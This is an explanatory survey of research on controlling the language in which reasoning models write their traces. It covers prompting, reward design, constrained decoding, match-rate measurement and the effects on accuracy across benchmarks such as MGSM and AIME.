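# Controlling the Language in Which AI Models Reason: Prompting, Training and the Effect on Accuracy

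## What the language of a reasoning trace is and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. This written reasoning is called the reasoning trace, and special markers usually separate it from the answer. The trace is ordinary text, most often in English or Chinese, and may be in a different language from the user's question. Since 2022, researchers have tried to control the language of the trace, at first through prompts and later through further training, and have measured how this affects accuracy.

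In a typical example, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave 250 school-level maths problems in Swahili to Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and told it to think in Swahili. The model got 80% of them right, but only about 2% of the sentences in its traces were in Swahili. Models that disregard such an instruction mostly think in English instead. A user who reads only Swahili therefore usually gets a correct answer but cannot check the reasoning behind it.

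Her exchange involves three languages. The question language is Swahili, the reasoning language is English, and the answer language is that of the final reply, which could be either. Reasoning in the question language is called native reasoning. Experimenters can vary the languages separately. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired eleven question languages with eleven requested reasoning languages. Even when both were Swahili, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 75% of its traces for hard maths problems in English. For training, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, also distinguish the language of the training questions from the language in which the model learns to reason, since a model can train on Telugu questions and be rewarded for English traces.

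### How a model comes to write a trace

Written-out reasoning began as a prompting technique called chain-of-thought. The prompt contains a few problems with step-by-step solutions, and the model answers a new problem in the same way. In a standard example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model writes that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, instead of answering "11" at once. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) tested the technique in eleven languages on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. Average accuracy was 18.6% when PaLM answered directly and 48.1% when it first wrote steps in the language of the question.

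Reasoning models need no such examples, because training has taught them to write long traces by default. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example traces and answers, including their language. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers, a program checks each one against the known solution, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The check covers the final answer and sometimes its layout, so it does not favour traces that the user can read.

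The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but it sometimes combined English and Chinese in one trace, which is known as code-switching. For the released model, DeepSeek added rounds of supervised fine-tuning and a reward for keeping to one language.

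RLVR often runs on a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others that the model gave to the same question. The model samples a group of *G* answers, each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

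Dobler and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and, only if the answer is correct, a further 0.5 for a trace in the chosen language. (They also reward correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) Suppose the model samples four answers to a Swahili question: a correct one with a Swahili trace, a correct one with an English trace, and two wrong ones. The rewards are 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.65. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. Training makes both correct answers more likely, but it pushes more than twice as strongly towards the one with the Swahili trace. If all four traces had been in English, none would have earned the bonus, and training on this group would not have favoured Swahili.

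*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, because rewards vary little within those groups. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a correct sample has an advantage of about 2.6 when it is the only success among eight, and 1.0 when four of the eight succeed. Some later work drops the division for this reason or others, and Dobler and colleagues train without it.

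### Match rate and the ways of detecting language

The studies usually measure control by the match rate, the share of traces written in the requested language. They differ in how they identify a trace's language.

The simplest way to measure the language of a trace is to give the whole trace one label. Qi and colleagues label each trace with langdetect, a free tool that compares text with language profiles built from Wikipedia, and count a match when the label is the requested language. They acknowledge that the tool can mislabel short stretches of maths and traces that mix languages.

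Another way is to count letters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which evaluates a Greek fine-tune, removes code and formulas from the trace and calculates the Greek share of the remaining Greek and Latin letters. Formulas would distort the count because mathematical markup uses Latin letters, and a single fraction command adds four of them. A trace passes if the Greek share is at least 90%. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) classes a trace as English or the target language if that language's share is at least 80%, and as mixed otherwise. Counting letters works for Greek or Bengali, but it can't distinguish Swahili from English because both use the Latin script. That requires a detector that recognises words.

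Zhao and colleagues instead split the trace into sentences, label the language of each with a detector called GlotLID, and report the proportion in the target language. This is a share of text rather than a share of traces, so a rate of 50% could mean that half the traces are wholly in Swahili, or that every trace changes language halfway through.

Take this four-sentence trace for the tennis-ball problem, written for illustration:

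> Ο Ρότζερ έχει 5 μπάλες και αγοράζει 2 κουτιά. Κάθε κουτί έχει 3 μπάλες, άρα αγοράζει 6. Wait, let me check. Συνολικά έχει 5 + 6 = 11 μπάλες.

In the Greek sentences, Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans. Each can has 3 balls, so he buys 6 balls and has 11 in all. The trace contains 82 Greek letters and 14 Latin ones.

| Method | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole trace | mostly Greek text | match |
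| Letter share, 90% needed | 85% Greek | no match |
| Letter share, 80% needed | 85% Greek | match |
| One label per sentence | 3 of 4 sentences Greek | 75%, with two switches |

All of these readings are valid. The sentence labels are the most informative for a reader who doesn't know English, because they show which part she cannot follow. An English passage of this length would barely change the letter share in a trace of several hundred sentences, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos also hand-labelled the sentences of about 150 traces per condition.

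Real traces show the same disagreement on a larger scale. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, define a code-switch as the first word of text in a new language, excluding formulas. They counted switches in the output of QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba model, on 500 maths problems in Chinese. The model switched language on 77.4% of the problems, but only 4.28% of its tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) were in a language other than Chinese, so giving each trace a single language label would miss most of the switching.

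Labelling each token separately errs in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues found that one model's traces on Bengali maths problems were 78% Bengali by sentence but only 5% by token. Even English traces for English questions scored 38% by token, against 90% by sentence. This is probably because a single token often contains too little text to identify its language, and because sentences contain borrowed and quoted words. Match rates are therefore comparable only when the same method produced them. Averages also depend on which languages they include. An average over the eleven languages of Qi and colleagues includes English, where most models comply without any attempt to control their language.

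### What a fair accuracy comparison holds fixed

Four sets of test questions recur in this field.

- MGSM consists of 250 grade-school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages from the English originals.
- AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, with a number as the answer to each problem.
- GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science.
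- PolyMath is a multilingual maths test with four levels of difficulty, the lowest of them roughly as hard as MGSM.

MGSM has become too easy for some purposes, since recent models exceed 90% on it in several widely used languages. Qi and colleagues combined it with machine-translated AIME and GPQA questions in a benchmark called XReasoning.

Researchers report the loss of accuracy from controlling the reasoning language in percentage points below a baseline, but they use different baselines. Qi and colleagues prefill the trace with a first sentence in the target language, which the model continues, and compare the result with a plain instruction that the model has often ignored. Dobler and colleagues compare a model rewarded for native reasoning with the same model rewarded for English. Because these comparisons measure different things, a difference between their results is not necessarily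 progress. Both comparisons are also informative only if the control worked. If both versions of a model kept reasoning in Chinese, their scores can't show whether it reasons more accurately in Chinese or English.

A comparison between trace languages has to use the same questions and the same answer language in both conditions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first found their fine-tuned model 17.5 points worse on Greek items than on English ones, but the English set had an easier mix of questions, so the gap did not show a penalty for reasoning in Greek. When they used identical items, required the same answer language and varied only the language of the trace, the difference was +1.4 points, which is within the noise.

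Answer format alone can produce a gap. In the same study, all twelve fine-tuned models showed a 3.0-point loss on commonsense questions, which became a 1.7-point gain when the answer had to be a single letter. The scoring program also misread Greek numbers. Greek writes 114,200 as 114.200, which the program read as 114.2, so it marked a correct answer wrong. MGSM keeps every answer in Arabic numerals, which avoids differences in digits but not in the use of dots and commas.

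The token limit, the maximum length that the experimenter allows a model to write, can also affect measured accuracy. Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested. Qi and colleagues capped every language at 16,392 tokens, which would hold about as many words in Greek as 6,800 tokens would in English. The ratio will be different for Thai or Telugu, but a trace in any language that needs more tokens than English for the same content will reach the limit sooner, and a trace cut off before the answer counts as a failure. This may explain some of the measured loss of accuracy from native reasoning. A fairer test would scale the limit by language, or at least report how many traces hit it.

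### Reasons for controlling the language

The main reason is oversight, since a user can check the working and catch a wrong assumption only if she can read it. Qi and colleagues base their case for control on this, but they concede that they assumed users want traces in their own language and did not test this with any users. Even when a user can read the working, the model may not have used it to reach its answer.

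Controlling the language may also raise accuracy, and the usual advice is to reason in English, whatever language the user speaks. In experiments by Dobler and colleagues, models rewarded for English traces scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on the languages they had trained on than models rewarded for native ones. But English is not best for every task. When Li and colleagues blocked all English words from the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on a general maths test in Chinese but rose on problems in the style of the Chinese university entrance examination. Choosing the language for accuracy may therefore produce a trace that the user cannot read, which defeats the first purpose of control.

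The third reason is cost, since providers pay for computation by the token. Some ideas take fewer tokens in one language than in another. For QwQ-32B-Preview, "undefined" is one token, while each of the two usual Chinese equivalents is two. Over a whole trace, the saving depends on the model as well as the language. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos taught models to reason in Greek, a Qwen model's median trace shrank to a third of its former length in tokens because the model wrote far fewer words. The median trace of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b grew by a factor of 1.6.

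## 2022 to mid-2025: English prompts, mixed-language reasoning and the first language rewards

Before reasoning models existed, researchers chose the language a model reasoned in through the examples in the prompt. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, the 2022 paper that introduced MGSM, compared three methods on PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. For native reasoning on Swahili questions, for example, the prompt began with up to six solved problems written entirely in Swahili. For English reasoning, the example questions stayed in Swahili but their solutions were in English. The third method translated every question into English with Google Translate first, so the model read and wrote only English.

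| Method | GPT-3, ten languages | GPT-3, Telugu | PaLM, ten languages | PaLM, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | 23.7% | 0.4% | 46.7% | 35.2% |
| English reasoning | 29.2% | 5.6% | 50.1% | 44.4% |
| Question translated first | 44.8% | 42.8% | 54.2% | 51.2% |

The averages exclude English questions, on which the three methods are identical, so PaLM's figure for native reasoning is slightly below the 48.1% given earlier. Telugu and Swahili are the languages in which native reasoning went worst for each model.

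Reasoning in English instead of the question's language raised GPT-3's accuracy by 5.5 points and PaLM's by 3.4. Translating the question into English as well added another 15.6 points for GPT-3 and 4.1 for PaLM. Because the models reasoned in English with or without the translation, the main difference was the language of the question. Most of GPT-3's difficulty therefore lay in understanding the question. Of 250 problems in Telugu, it solved 1 when reasoning in Telugu, 14 when reasoning in English, and 107 when the questions were also translated.

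The benefit of reasoning in English also varied by language. PaLM gained 9.6 points in Japanese and 9.2 in Swahili, but lost 0.8 in Chinese and 3.2 in Thai. Those losses amount to two and eight problems, which could easily be chance. A language's share of the training text did not predict accuracy well either. Thai made up 0.04% of PaLM's training data and German 3.5%, yet PaLM solved 52.8% of the Thai problems and 49.2% of the German ones when it reasoned in the language of the problem. The paper concluded that reasoning in English was competitive with reasoning in the problem's language or better, which made it a useful baseline for later research.

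The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of reasoning language. With the reasoning in English throughout, PaLM averaged 51.3% over all eleven languages when the example questions were in the language of the test question, 48.7% when they came from a mixture of six widely used languages, and 34.7% when they were all in English. In Russian, switching the example questions from Russian to English cut accuracy from 55.6% to 23.6%. A prompt that sets the reasoning language through examples can therefore change accuracy for reasons unrelated to that language.

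Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, replaced the examples with an explicit request for English. Their method, cross-lingual-thought prompting, uses an English template with six parts. These are a role for the model as an expert in the task and the language, the question, an instruction to retell it in English, a statement of the task, an instruction to answer step by step, and the answer format. Given the tennis-ball problem in Swahili, the model would first write in English that Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and then solve it. The model therefore does the translation itself, whereas the earlier experiment used Google Translate.

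They tested the template on MGSM, without solved examples, on two OpenAI models of the time:

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Question translated, then basic prompt | 15.7% | 27.1% |
| Request to think step by step | 25.7% | 45.5% |
| Cross-lingual-thought prompt | 23.9% | 70.0% |

gpt-3.5-turbo scored 24.5 points higher with the template than with a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, but the older text-davinci-003 scored slightly lower. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gained less than the OpenAI models, which Huang and colleagues attributed to its weakness at following multi-step instructions.

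It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from English. The template adds a role and an answer format as well as the English retelling, and the translated questions came without a request for steps, so no condition tests translation and step-by-step reasoning together without the rest of the template. The plain request for steps was in English and didn't specify a language for the reasoning, so some of those answers may have used English reasoning anyway. By 2023, the evidence favoured English where accuracy was the only aim, especially for models that understood the question language poorly. Neither paper's goal was to produce reasoning that a Swahili speaker could read.

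### DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral

The language of a reasoning model's trace depends on training as well as on the prompt. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for giving a correct final answer and for putting its working between the required markers, weighting the two equally. It did not constrain the content of the working because it wanted to see how reasoning would develop, so nothing discouraged the model from mixing languages. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English because its base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages.

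Li and colleagues looked for the training stage at which language mixing appears. They gave successive models the Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 school and early-university maths problems, and counted the problems on which each model switched languages at least once.

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | plus fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% |
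| QwQ-32B-Preview | plus RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | plus RLVR, later release | 29.2% |

According to Li and colleagues, models learn not to mix languages because fine-tuning examples are mostly in one language and human raters prefer single-language answers, and RLVR then removes that pressure. They call their claim about RLVR preliminary because the models differ in more than that one stage. The lower figure for the later QwQ release may mean that Alibaba had added a language constraint. On English problems, even QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages only 0.6% of the time, so almost all the switching was from Chinese to English.

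The DeepSeek models fit the pattern less well. R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and the released R1 on 27.1%, although only R1 had been rewarded for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suspect that their sampling method, which always took the most probable next token, caused this result. R1-Zero still had the larger share of text in the other language, 0.82% of its output compared with 0.38% for R1, so it switched less often but stayed in the other language longer when it did.

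To see how reinforcement learning might encourage mixing, they also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. At the start, mixed responses scored 0.44 on average and single-language ones 0.28, so GRPO would have favoured the mixed ones. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, 0.61 against 0.56, yet the share of mixed responses still rose to 100%. The shares are all multiples of 1/64, so the figures for each checkpoint may come from as few as 64 responses, in which case nine were in a single language at step 1,200. The results show that mixing can increase during reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence that it increases because it helps the model score higher.

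DeepSeek's remedy for R1 was a language consistency reward, equal to the share of the words in the trace that are in the target language:

*R*_language = (target-language words in the trace) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek added this language reward directly to the other rewards, for both general requests and reasoning problems. If a correct answer is worth 1 and formatting is ignored, a correct answer to a Chinese question earns 1.8 when its trace is 80% Chinese, and a wrong answer with an entirely Chinese trace earns 1.0.

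Dobler and colleagues, by contrast, give the language bonus only when the answer is correct. The difference matters on hard questions. If the model samples four wrong answers with traces that are 100%, 90%, 60% and 50% Chinese, DeepSeek's formula gives them rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and so advantages of about +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. Training then pushes the model towards Chinese as strongly as it would towards a correct answer on another question, even though all four answers are wrong. Under Dobler and colleagues' rule, none of the four would receive the bonus, so the group would not push the model towards any language.

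Counting words also gives partial credit, so one English technical term in a long Chinese trace barely lowers the reward. A single pass-or-fail reward for the whole response is cruder, and *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found a model passing such a check with traces full of both Chinese and English words.

DeepSeek tested its language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of starting data as R1. The language of the traces stayed consistent with the reward but became less consistent without it as training went on, an early sign of the drift that researchers studied more closely from June 2025. Accuracy on the maths benchmark was comparable either way, while the reward slightly lowered accuracy on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces.

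Li and colleagues cite this experiment as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning, but a slight fall on one of two benchmarks in a small model is weak evidence. The full-size model's scores don't isolate the effect of keeping to one language, because too much else changed between versions. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The first fine-tuned version of R1 scored 59.0%, a fall that DeepSeek attributes to the small set of fine-tuning examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0%, and the released model reached 79.8%. On GPQA, R1 finished at 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

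R1's language control also covered little beyond Chinese and English. DeepSeek warned that the model might reason, and even answer, in English when the question was in another language.

*Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the French company Mistral constrained to reason in the user's language. Mistral tested the larger version, Magistral Medium, on the 2024 AIME translated into French, Spanish, German, Italian, Russian and Chinese. The model wrote both its reasoning and its answer in the language of the question. Accuracy was 4.3 to 9.9 percentage points lower than on the English originals, a difference of one to three problems.

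Mistral suggests that the constraint on the reasoning language may explain the drop in accuracy, but adds that the base model lost about as much on the translated questions. If that is right, the constraint may have had little effect on accuracy. The test can't separate the effect of the question's language from that of the trace's language because it changes both together, as native reasoning did on MGSM.

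### Forcing one language or one script

Researchers can also control the language without retraining, by limiting the tokens that a model may write. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of all tokens in the unwanted language or script to zero before the model picks one, so none of those tokens can appear in the reasoning trace.

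Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, after sorting its switches into four kinds. The most common was a single word or phrase, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The model also used English for technical terms like "polynomial long division", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", perhaps because its training examples contained them. The fourth kind was a complete switch to English, which sometimes happened when the model was stuck, mostly on harder problems that it often failed to solve in either language.

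The model solved 90.6% of the Chinese MATH500 problems when it was free to use English. Blocking English lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, to about 85%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, *p* = 0.0017). Blocking English had the opposite effect on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance examination. The model already did better on the Chinese originals than on English translations, 87.7% against 84.3%, and blocking English raised its accuracy further. Li and colleagues reason that the model was stronger in Chinese on this material, which is common in Chinese training text, and that its tendency to switch to English lowered its accuracy.

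They acknowledge that some of the loss on MATH500 may come from the blocking itself. When the model is about to write "undefined", it has to use the next most likely permitted token instead, even though the sentence was leading up to an English word. A model trained to reason in Chinese would have built the sentence differently. The 5.6-point loss is therefore better evidence about the effect of interrupting QwQ's usual way of writing than about the effect of reasoning in Chinese.

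Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, applied the same technique to writing systems and to more languages. A script is easier to block than a language because its characters identify it, while several languages can share tokens. They tested three models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The task was Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out from their statements who is which. The restriction applied only to the trace, so the models could write the answer in any script.

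Average accuracy of the three models was as follows:

| Question language | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Restricting the trace to Latin letters raised accuracy by 14 percentage points in Arabic, 24 in Hindi and 21 in Japanese. Wang and colleagues also report relative gains of up to 110%. In Hindi, for example, the largest model went from 33% to 71%. The restriction also allows languages such as French and Spanish, but English was the main language that these models mixed in. The result therefore agrees with the prompting experiments of 2022 and 2023, in which reasoning in English worked best for questions in languages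 that the model handled poorly.

When the models had to reason in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, they solved only 5% of the puzzles (second column), which is discouraging for a Hindi speaker who wants to read the trace. This loss is far larger than any in the MGSM comparison, but training on R1's outputs had taught these models to reason mainly in English and Chinese.

Accuracy fell by at most one point in English, French and Chinese when the models had to keep to the script of the question. By contrast, QwQ-32B-Preview lost 5.6 points in Chinese on MATH500. The experiments used different models and tasks, and the tasks may explain much of the gap, because logic puzzles about knights need few of the technical terms that led QwQ to switch to English.

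Wang and colleagues conclude that allowing the question's own script alongside Latin or Chinese characters gives poorer results, but the 32-billion-parameter model did best on Arabic puzzles in that condition. It solved 37% with Arabic script alone, 45% with Chinese characters alone and 81% with both. The other two models showed nothing similar, so the benefit of mixing scripts may be specific to a particular model and language.

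They also measured how mixing varies with difficulty. They labelled each line of a trace with its language and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of lines in language *i*. Entropy is zero if the whole trace is in one language and highest if the languages have equal shares. For the 70-billion-parameter model it averaged 0.11 on elementary maths questions, 0.32 on high-school ones and 0.39 on college ones. Mixed traces are therefore likely to have a lower success rate than unmixed ones even if mixing does no harm, simply because they come from harder questions.

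The language mixing in the traces also resembled what happens inside the models. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity of each intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. For Hindi puzzles, most of these words were in Latin script, and Devanagari appeared only in the final layers. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written trace. Mixing therefore looks more like the model's usual internal language leaking into the trace than like a tactic, although a correlation across seven difficulty levels can't establish which causes which.

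### Whether mixing helps

Li and colleagues conclude that models adopt language mixing as a strategy because it improves their reasoning. Logic-RL, an experiment on logic puzzles earlier in 2025, had instead found higher accuracy for answers that did not mix languages. Li and colleagues object that it used a single set of puzzles.

Their test of individual switches only modestly supports their conclusion. At points where QwQ-32B-Preview switched language or could have done so, they generated the rest of the answer both with and without the switch. They labelled 2,670 such points in the entrance-examination problems. At 76% of them, the switch made no difference to whether the final answer was right. At 14% it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and at 10% it did the reverse. Some of the effects in both directions are probably accidental, because changing a single token can alter the rest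 of a long trace.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a switch will help. During generation, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced those it predicted would help. This raised accuracy over the unmodified model by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the entrance-examination problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 over five random splits of the data. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a probe trained on the examination problems raised accuracy by 3.3 points, or one problem, and a probe trained on MATH500 produced no gain. Well-chosen switches may therefore add a point or two of accuracy for a model that is fluent in both languages. These results don't show that mixing languages generally improves reasoning, and they cover only maths in Chinese and English.

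In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (April 2026), Lin and Jurgens ran a much broader test, using about 14,000 reasoning traces from 17 models in 23 languages, on tasks ranging from maths to moral reasoning. They used half of the traces to develop a classification of language switches and the other half to relate switching to correct answers. Their statistical model allowed for differences between models, languages and questions, which removes much of the distortion caused by hard questions producing more mixing.

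They measured several properties that a single count of switches would not distinguish. Density is the probability that the next word is in a different language from the last one. Balance measures how evenly the languages share the text. A 100-word trace that is half Swahili and half English has perfect balance whatever the order of the words. If all the Swahili words come first, there is one switch in 99 possible places, so the density is about 0.01. If the languages alternate word by word, the density is 1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, also rated each mixed trace for accuracy (whether the words in the other language had the right meaning) and fluency (whether the mixture read naturally).

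In these traces, correct answers were positively associated with accurate switching, but had no significant association with fluency or with how often the traces switched languages. Accuracy and fluency ratings could differ widely for the same language. For example, traces for Burmese questions read smoothly but often used words with the wrong meaning. If mixing were useful in itself, as the stronger reading of Li and colleagues implies, traces that switched more often should have done better.

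Lin and Jurgens repeated the analysis on 80,532 responses from three smaller models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Amharic and Yoruba. In this larger set, dense switching was associated with wrong answers. Accurate switching was again associated with correct answers, as was a more even balance of languages. The findings on density and balance are compatible because a trace with one long passage in each language is balanced without being dense. The main language of the trace had the largest association with correctness. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high when the trace was mainly in English as when it was mainly in the language of the question.

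The link with accurate switching is more consistent than the link with density, but it doesn't show that accurate switches cause correct answers. A model that translates a question's terms correctly has probably understood the question, and would be more likely to solve it in any language. The ratings are also uncertain, because when checked against human judges' scores on another set of mixed-language text, the correlation for fluency was only 0.45.

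For a more direct test, Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned the three models on six kinds of material, with a budget of a million tokens for each kind in each language. Training on example reasoning traces, whether in the native language, English or a mix, produced almost no significant change in how the models switched languages. Training on plain sentences to translate into English, which contained no reasoning, made switches more accurate and made English the main language of the trace more often. It also raised accuracy on the reasoning questions by 2.3 points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, the four languages with the least training text.

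The effect was 4.2 points better in those four languages than in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, which implies a loss of about 2 points in those three. Where translation training improved accuracy, it did so partly by moving more of the reasoning into English, so fewer speakers of those languages could read the traces.

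## May 2025: instructions, prefilled openings and small fine-tunes compared

The prompting experiments of 2022 and 2023 used solved examples or English templates to set the reasoning language of models that had not been trained to write long traces. In May 2025, two groups tested ways for a user to choose the language of a reasoning model's trace. Qi and colleagues compared an instruction, a prefilled opening and a very small fine-tune, mostly on hard problems. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of added text on grade-school maths. Both groups found ways to change the language of nearly every trace, but the loss of accuracy ranged from none to most of the model's correct answers.

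### Six models and three methods

Qi and colleagues tested six open models. Four are the 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter models in DeepSeek's Distilled-R1 series, which were trained on the outputs of the larger R1. The other two are the 7 and 32 billion parameter models in the Skywork-OR1 series.

The questions came from the group's XReasoning benchmark, which includes the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The paper reports 370 questions in each of eleven languages. The files that co-author Shan Chen posted as shanchen (2025), *XReasoning*, contain 30 questions from each AIME and about 198 from GPQA, which would make about 508 with MGSM's 250. The difference doesn't affect the main results, because the paper reports each test separately. But there are only 60 AIME questions, so each one is worth 1.7 percentage points for any one pairing of question language and reasoning language.

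The instruction was to always think in a given language, and it was written in that language. For the prefilled opening, the experimenters kept this instruction and began the trace with a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in Swahili". The fine-tuning experiments covered only the 7-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 and three languages.

A prefilled opening works because a language model writes one token at a time and chooses each one in the light of everything before it. The probability of a whole trace is the product of these choices:

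*P*(trace | prompt) = ∏ *P*(*x*ₜ | prompt, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. With only an instruction, the model also chooses the first words, and training has made some of them very likely. Given a geometry problem in Japanese and told to think in Japanese, Distilled-R1-32B began in Chinese with the equivalent of "OK, now I need to solve this geometry problem". After a few words of Chinese, more Chinese is the most likely continuation, since ordinary text seldom changes language in mid-sentence. A prefilled opening takes the choice of the first words away from the model, so the first token it picks already follows a sentence in the requested language.

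As an invented example, suppose an instruction gives a 30% chance that the first sentence of a trace is in Swahili, a prefilled opening guarantees it, and each later sentence has a 99.9% chance of keeping the language of the one before it. A trace of about 100 sentences would then be wholly in Swahili 27% of the time with the instruction and 90% of the time with the opening. Even with the opening, nothing keeps the model from switching languages later.

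Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, found that two of DeepSeek's distilled models often switched to English partway through their reasoning, even when the prompt was entirely in another language. The early reasoning also varied more between attempts in languages with little training text. When they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with the openings of reasoning traces from widely used languages, its accuracy rose, so the start of a trace can influence how well a model reasons as well as which language it uses.

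### Match rate and accuracy

Each cell in the following table gives the average result across the languages, first with the instruction alone and then with the prefilled opening.

| Model | AIME match rate | AIME accuracy | MGSM match rate | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1 1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 54.0% → 86.1% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| Distilled-R1 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 79.3% → 93.9% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
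| Distilled-R1 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 83.2% → 97.0% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| Distilled-R1 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 72.8% → 92.1% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

On AIME, every model followed the instruction in fewer than half of its traces. The prefilled opening raised the match rate above 80% for all six models and above 95% for the three largest. Accuracy fell by 2.1 to 15.2 points on AIME and by 3.2 to 13.8 on GPQA.

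Qi and colleagues write that the accuracy loss shrinks as models grow. On AIME, this fits better as a share of each model's correct answers than in percentage points. The two 32-billion-parameter models lost about a third of their correct answers, and the four smaller models lost between 44% and 52%. In percentage points, the largest loss was for Skywork-OR1-32B, the most accurate of the six. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 2.1 points because it had solved so few problems before.

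The 1.5-point gain for Distilled-R1-32B on MGSM is weak evidence that reasoning in other languages does not reduce accuracy on easy problems. With the instruction alone, 94% of its traces were already in the requested language, so the prefilled opening changed the language of only about one trace in twenty. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had more traces to change, lost 4.2 points on the same questions.

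### Which languages the models avoided

The average match rate of 46.3% for Distilled-R1-32B on AIME covers all 121 pairings of question language and reasoning language, including some that few users would want, such as Telugu questions with French reasoning. When the model received an instruction to reason in the language of the question, it complied about two-thirds of the time. The appendix gives the detected language of these traces, shown here for nine languages:

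| Question and requested language | Traces in that language | Most common other language |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 100% | none |
| Bengali | 98% | English (2%) |
| Telugu | 97% | English (3%) |
| German | 96% | English (2%) |
| Chinese | 91% | English (under 1%) |
| Thai | 42% | Chinese (36%) |
| Swahili | 25% | English (75%) |
| Japanese | 9% | Chinese (80%) |
| French | 3% | English (97%) |

(The detector gave labels outside the eleven languages to some traces, including 8% of those for Chinese.)

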